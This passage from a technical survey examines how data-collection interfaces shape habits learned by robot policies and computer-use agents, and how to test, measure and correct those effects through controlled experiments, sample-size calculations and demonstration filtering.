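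In an essay that month, Aleksi Pietikäinen argued that AlphaStar had picked up this redundant clicking and could not unlearn it. In his account, DeepMind had to allow a high rate of actions to leave room for the wasted clicks, and the agent could then use that allowance for bursts of superhumanly fast and precise actions in battle.

In its announcement, DeepMind said that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, well below the professionals, although its actions might be more precise. DeepMind attributed the lower rate partly to training on human games, which led the agent to mimic the way people play. It was Pietikäinen, not DeepMind, who inferred that AlphaStar had inherited useless clicks and that this explained its limits.

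DeepMind's paper in *Nature* later that year described a newer version of AlphaStar with two features that make the inference more plausible. Training penalised the agent for moving away from the policy learned from people, and the new limit of 22 actions in five seconds did not count duplicates. Repeating a click would therefore have disadvantaged the agent very little, and the formula above predicts that such a habit can survive. Confirming the inference would require counting redundant clicks before and after reinforcement learning.

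### Giving the agent a demonstration at run time

An agent can also receive a demonstration while it works, without any change to its parameters. *UI-Mate* divides a recording into subtasks, each with a goal, a description of the actions and a test for completion. The agent sees the whole checklist but only the details of the current subtask. It moves to the next subtask when the live screen passes the test.

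The agent may follow the recording even when the screen requires a different action. Suppose the recorded person clicks "Save" and then closes the program, but in the live task a warning appears that a file with that name already exists. An agent that copies the recording may overwrite the file. If every recording in training matched the live task, copying always worked, so training did little to teach the agent to check for differences.

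*UI-Mate* discourages copying in two ways. Its descriptions contain no click coordinates, so the agent has to find each button on the live screen. Its training also included demonstrations that didn't match the screen or were unrelated to it. When a demonstration conflicts with the screen, the agent is meant to follow the screen.

On 33 office tasks, giving the agent one demonstration per task raised its full success rate from 17.2% to 35.4%, and the average share of each task completed from 67.9% to 81.1%. Each demonstration was a stronger AI agent's successful attempt at the same task, so the results show that the agent can use a known solution, but not that it can adapt one. The benchmark also has 45 tasks paired with human recordings of related tasks, which would be a better test of adaptation, but the paper leaves their systematic evaluation for later.

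*Work2Skill* uses 350 human recordings, which total about eight and a half hours. A language model inspects each recording and writes general instructions covering, for example, which steps depend on each other and how to check the result. Four models given these instructions scored 4.7 to 10.5 points higher than the same models without them on 64 personal and office tasks, and 3.1 to 7.5 points higher on 286 tasks from OSWorld-Verified.

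The instructions also helped when details of the 64 tasks were changed, such as the destination and date of a flight. Scores rose by 3.9 to 8.6 points, so the models weren't only repeating recorded values. But the changed tasks used the same applications, so this doesn't show that the instructions would help on a redesigned screen.

How a recording is described affects whether it helps. On the OSWorld-Verified tasks, all four models scored 0.3 to 2.7 points lower with guidance based on ShowUI-Aloha's action-by-action descriptions of the same recordings than with no guidance. The differences are small enough to be chance, but they don't support giving an agent a bare list of actions. What the recorder captures also matters. With one model on the 64 tasks, leaving out the screenshots, the descriptions of on-screen elements or the key log lowered the score by 5.0 to 10.6 points.

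Run-time demonstrations suit procedures that change often, because a person can replace an outdated recording without retraining the agent. They also make an interface habit easier to remove. Someone can delete a needless detour from the written instructions, but removing one learned in training may require new data or a reward that penalizes it.

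## Testing whether the interface caused the behaviour

Before collecting new data or changing the reward, a team should check that the interface caused the behaviour. Suppose a robot policy stops briefly before every grasp. The operators who recorded the demonstrations may have paused because their video was delayed or because they were beginners, or the robot may be pausing to compute its next action chunk. The team can't tell which explanation is right by watching the policy, so it needs a controlled experiment.

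### Changing one feature

The team first defines a numerical measure of the habit, such as the number of stops longer than 0.3 seconds in the last 10 cm before a grasp. Choosing the measure before collecting data prevents anyone from later picking whichever one shows a difference.

The team then prepares two versions of the interface that differ only in that one uses software to delay the operator's video by 200 ms. Both versions record the undelayed images, so the two trained policies receive the same kind of observation. The same operators use both versions in short alternating blocks, starting from the same marked positions. The team collects an equal number of demonstrations with each version, in the same action format, and trains a policy on each dataset using the same learning method.

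The team counts stops in the demonstrations as well as in the policies' own runs, because the combination narrows down the cause.

| Stops in demonstrations | Stops in policy runs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More with delay | More with delay | The delay caused the habit |
| More with delay | No difference | Training smoothed the habit out |
| No difference | More with delay | Chance, or an unnoticed difference between the datasets |
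| No difference | Frequent in both | The cause lies elsewhere, such as the task or the robot's software |

In the first case, the team can also calculate how much of the habit remained after training. In the AgiBot detour experiment, for example, policies kept about 90% of the extra path length. Success rates are also worth reporting, but they may not reveal the habit, since a policy can stop before every grasp and still succeed every time.

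The third row often requires checking the recorder. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* warns that misaligned timestamps can shift actions relative to observations by several frames, and that the model learns the shift as if it were real. Retraining each policy from a few random seeds shows how much difference chance alone makes.

The test runs need as much care as the data collection. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, summarises the field's usual protocol. Researchers write the success criteria in advance, match the starting conditions using image overlays, and alternate the policies within a session without the evaluator knowing which one is running. The runs are scored by someone who didn't write the criteria.

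### How many runs and how many people

Suppose one policy truly succeeds 70% of the time and the other 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the team needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.84\times 0.37}{0.01}\approx 290$$

runs of each policy. *Physical AI* (2026) gives a similar figure, about 356, for telling 60% from 70%. Robot studies most often run 10 to 20 trials, according to *PhAIL* (2026), a robot benchmark. In a worked example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17, and there is still an 11% chance that the second is better.

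Matching the starting conditions can reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference, assuming that the two policies get different results in 30% of pairs. Scoring partial progress also helps. The survey reports that detecting one gap took 80 trials when they were scored as success or failure, but only 18 with a continuous score. That reduction came from a sequential test, which lets researchers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes such a test for graded scores. Repeatedly checking an ordinary significance test and stopping at the first positive result would produce too many false alarms.

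Differences in habits often take fewer runs to detect than differences in success. If one policy averages four stops per run and the other averages two, each with a standard deviation of two, about 16 runs of each policy give the same 80% chance of detecting the difference. A team that only wants to know where the stops came from may not need hundreds of runs.

But all these numbers concern two finished policies. With 290 runs of each, the team can be fairly sure which policy is better, yet the result might reverse with other operators. To draw a conclusion about the interface, the team could have each of $J$ people use both versions and train a separate policy on each person's data from each version. The standard error of the average difference is then roughly

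$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{J}\left(\tau^2+\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}\right)}$$

where $p$ is the typical success rate, $n$ is the number of runs per policy and $\tau$ is how much the true effect varies from person to person, including the luck of training. If $\tau$ is 15 points and $p$ is 75%, detecting a 10-point average effect takes about 28 people with 30 runs per policy. Running each policy 300 times would still require 19 people, and would raise the total from 1,680 runs to 11,400. Beyond a few dozen runs per policy, recruiting more people is usually the better use of effort.

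### Operator skill and the learning method

Differences between people can be larger than any difference an interface is likely to cause. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced robomimic, a set of simulated tasks and human demonstrations. Six people controlled the robot through the same teleoperation system and gave 50 demonstrations each per task. The team grouped them into two "worse", two "okay" and two "better" operators. The table shows success rates for plain behavioural cloning and for a version with a recurrent network, which remembers earlier observations.

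| Demonstrations from | Can, plain | Can, with memory | Nut on peg, plain | Nut on peg, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse operators (100) | 56.7% | 92.0% | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Okay operators (100) | 72.0% | 95.3% | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Better operators (100) | 83.3% | 99.3% | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Worse and better (200) | 76.0% | 100.0% | 46.7% | 73.3% |

On the nut task, the plain policy's success varied by 37 points even though the interface stayed the same. If the better operators had all used one device and the worse operators another, the device would have appeared to make a large difference.

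The table also shows that the effect of operator skill depends on the learning method. On the can task, the gap between better and worse operators was 27 points for the plain policy but only 7 for the policy with memory. On the nut task, adding the worse operators' demonstrations to the better operators' lowered the plain policy's success by 12 points but raised that of the policy with memory by 7. An interface could likewise appear harmful with one method and harmless with another, so a team should repeat the comparison with at least two.

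The rule for choosing a saved version of the policy also affects the results. These figures use the best version from each training run. When Mandlekar and colleagues instead used the version with the lowest validation loss or the last one saved, success fell by between 10% and 100% of its value. The team should choose one rule in advance and apply it to both interfaces.

Having everyone use both interfaces removes most differences in skill, but the order then matters. In *Consistency Matters*, Sakr, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 24 people to guide a robot arm by hand to press buttons, in three rounds on one day and three on another. Models trained on the first round succeeded 52% of the time on average, compared with 85% for those trained on the last. The clear improvement came between the two days. A fixed order can therefore favour the later interface, as may have happened in the bare-hand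 experiment by Akash and colleagues.

After practising with both versions of the interface, half the operators should start with one and half with the other. Assigning people to separate groups based on a short skill test is less reliable. In *RoboCrowd* (2024), which collected demonstrations from the public, performance in a tutorial was only loosely related to the quality of later demonstrations.

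### Which demonstrations enter the comparison

A slow interface produces fewer usable demonstrations per hour. If one version yields 60 in an hour and the other 30, the team can train on 30 from each or on everything collected. Training on 30 from each shows how the interface affects behaviour. Training on everything shows which interface is the better choice for a fixed amount of collection time, but it shouldn't be presented as evidence of the interface's effect on behaviour, because the amount of data also differs. The team can report both results from the same recordings.

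Keeping only successful attempts can also distort the comparison. Suppose a task has 100 easy starting positions and 100 hard ones. Operators using interface A succeed in 95 easy attempts and 80 hard ones, while those using interface B succeed in 95 easy attempts and 20 hard ones. Hard positions make up 46% of the successful demonstrations from A but 17% of those from B. The policy trained on B's data may fail at hard positions because it has seen so few of them, even if B's recordings are just as good.

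The team can prevent this imbalance by collecting demonstrations until each starting position has the same number of successes. They should also keep the failures and count the attempts, since if an interface takes five tries per success, the successful runs will be unusually lucky or careful. *Learning from the Best* (2026) points out that filtering by success or length still misses differences in quality among successful demonstrations.

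### Measuring consistency before training

Training dozens of policies takes a lot of computation, so a quick measure of the demonstrations would be useful for early screening. Sakr and colleagues tested consistency as such a measure in the button task and in a second task, where 30 people guided a robot arm to carry a bottle under an obstacle without spilling. For each set of demonstrations, they calculated the range (largest value minus smallest) of measures such as path length, jerk and joint effort. A clustering algorithm used these ranges to sort the sets into a consistent and an inconsistent group.

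Models trained on consistent sets scored 76% in the button task, compared with 24% for inconsistent sets. In the bottle task, the scores were 79% and 25%, but the difference was smaller when the bottle started somewhere new (81% and 49%). Path length and jerk were among the measures most strongly linked with success in both tasks.

The researchers describe the link as an association because nobody deliberately varied how consistent the demonstrations were. People who were still working out how to get the arm around a box gave inconsistent demonstrations, which may also have been worse in other ways. All the demonstrations came from hand guidance, so the study doesn't show whether the same ranges would rank different control devices correctly.

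*An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) found that path length and jerk sometimes tracked demonstration quality but behaved inconsistently across tasks and datasets, which is another reason for caution. It examined the measures themselves rather than their range within one person's set of demonstrations, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

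A consistency measure also can't detect a habit that all operators share. If a badly placed camera makes every operator take the same detour, the demonstrations will look very consistent. The measure is best for choosing which versions of an interface to test fully and for noticing when an operator needs more practice.

### Correcting operators as they work

If the experiment points to the interface as the cause, the team can fix how demonstrations are collected or clean the recordings afterwards. The most direct fix is to change the interface, but feedback can also help operators use the existing one better.

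*Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that reviews each attempt as soon as it ends. One model uses images to track progress through the task, while other software checks for jerky motion, stalls, an unsteady gripper and commands near their limits. A language model then generates feedback for the operator on what went wrong, when, and what to change. On 100 recorded attempts, the system caught 24 of 28 failures and wrongly flagged two of 72 successes. Feedback took about 20 seconds if the analysis began during the attempt, compared with 15 seconds for an expert.

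Three novices then tried the system on a humanoid robot. In a task that involved passing an object from one hand to the other, the operator who received feedback succeeded in 86.7% of 30 attempts, and the two who didn't succeeded in 66.7% and 53.3%. This is weak evidence because three people could easily differ this much without any feedback. The system also counted the errors that determined success, so the first operator was coached on the same errors used to score the attempts. The researchers trained no policies on the demonstrations.

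Before asking operators to follow the advice, the team should exempt pauses to look for a hidden object from the warnings about stalling.

### Filtering the recordings afterwards

Filtering needs no change to the interface and works on data the team already has. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) uses a policy's failures to find unreliable demonstrations. Its method, Demo-SCORE, trains a policy on all the demonstrations and runs it at several stages of training. A small classifier learns to tell the robot states in successful runs from those in failed runs. Demo-SCORE then removes the demonstrations that look too much like the failures and trains a new policy on the rest.

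In a simulated task that mixed a skilled person's demonstrations with scripted ones, the filter raised average success at putting a nut on a peg from 79.9% to 94.4%. It removed between 16% and 67% of the demonstrations, depending on the mixture. On four real tasks, success rose by almost 30 percentage points on average, with 30 trials per policy. In one of these tasks, the filter tended to remove demonstrations in which the operator grasped a pen by the edge of its cap, which had worked for the operators but not for the policy.

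Demo-SCORE targets habits that cause failure, so its classifier isn't designed to remove a detour that wastes five seconds but never causes the task to fail. The method also needs an initial policy that succeeds at least occasionally or completes parts of the task.

Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, score demonstrations without running a policy. Their method, DemInf, estimates how much each demonstration contributes to

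$$I(S;A)=H(A)-H(A\mid S)$$

where $S$ is the state and $A$ the action. The score is high when the actions vary overall but are predictable in each situation. Demonstrations that depend on a cue the cameras miss therefore tend to score lower. Training on the better-scoring demonstrations improved success on robomimic tasks by 5% to 10%.

Hejna and colleagues warn that the score can favour long pauses, because standing still is very predictable. This is a serious weakness when the suspected fault is a delay that makes operators wait. They recommend removing pauses before using the method.

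Both methods can discard useful variety. In a real-world task, putting a pen in a cup, a policy trained on all 60 demonstrations did slightly better than one trained on the 30 that DemInf selected, even though the operator had deliberately made mistakes in half of the 60. Fifteen trials per policy are too few to establish a small difference, but the researchers reasonably suggest that a hard task may need the extra images even when the actions are poor. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may narrow the range of situations a policy can handle, and advise against using it for pre-training. In the pillar example, a filter might keep only the left-hand route because more operators took it.

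A filter also can't add missing information, such as the on-camera search for the hidden block. When information is missing, or a habit appears in every demonstration, the team can only fix the problem at the source. When only some operators have the habit, filtering is worth trying first, with a test of the final policy on unusual starting positions. In the interface experiment itself, the team should compare the datasets before filtering them, because a filter may remove different kinds of demonstration from each.

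### A matching experiment for language agents

The same design could test whether an interface changes the habits of a computer-use agent. A second monitor would be a good feature to vary. Many office workers keep a customer record open on one screen while filling in a form on the other, but a recorder may save only the screen with the form. The recordings then don't show where the worker found the customer's address, so an agent trained on them may learn to enter an address without looking it up.

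In the proposed experiment, 24 people would fill in forms using two set-ups. One would show the record on an unrecorded second monitor, and the other would show it in a browser tab on the recorded screen. Both would have the same mouse, keyboard, recording software and available commands. Each task would have two versions with different customers, so that everyone could do it in both set-ups without remembering the answers. Half the people would start with each set-up, and which version went with which set-up would alternate.

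If each person completed 40 tasks in each set-up, the team would collect 1,920 demonstrations. At the pace and cost of the AgentNet project, these would take about 192 hours and cost roughly $1,700. The team would divide the people into six groups of four and fine-tune the same base model separately on each group's 160 demonstrations from each set-up, producing a pair of agents per group. If the second monitor made no difference, all six pairs would differ in the same direction only about 3% of the time.

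All the agents would then work on one screen, with the record available in a tab. Software can run hundreds of tests overnight, so 300 new tasks per agent is realistic. They should include three kinds of task:

- The address is only in the record, so the agent should open it.
- The user has already given the address, so opening the record wastes time.
- The record has no address, so the agent should ask or stop.

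The main measure is how often the agent enters an address that it has neither read nor been given. The secondary measures are success, the number of steps and unnecessary look-ups. The base model should be tested in the same way before imitation training, because current models may already look up missing details reliably. If they do, the experiment would show whether imitation makes them less reliable.

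Demonstrations on one screen will probably contain more steps because people have to switch tabs, so a further comparison should match the total number of steps, as Zisselman and colleagues did for their blindfolded demonstrators. The team should also leave out model-written reasoning at first, because a model given the recorded action could make up a source for the address.

Training one more agent would help identify the cause without new demonstrations. The team would train it on the two-monitor recordings with the text of the customer record added to each observation, and supply the same text during testing. If this agent copies the correct address while the original two-monitor agent makes one up, the demonstrators' actions were fine, but the recording lacked the information they relied on.
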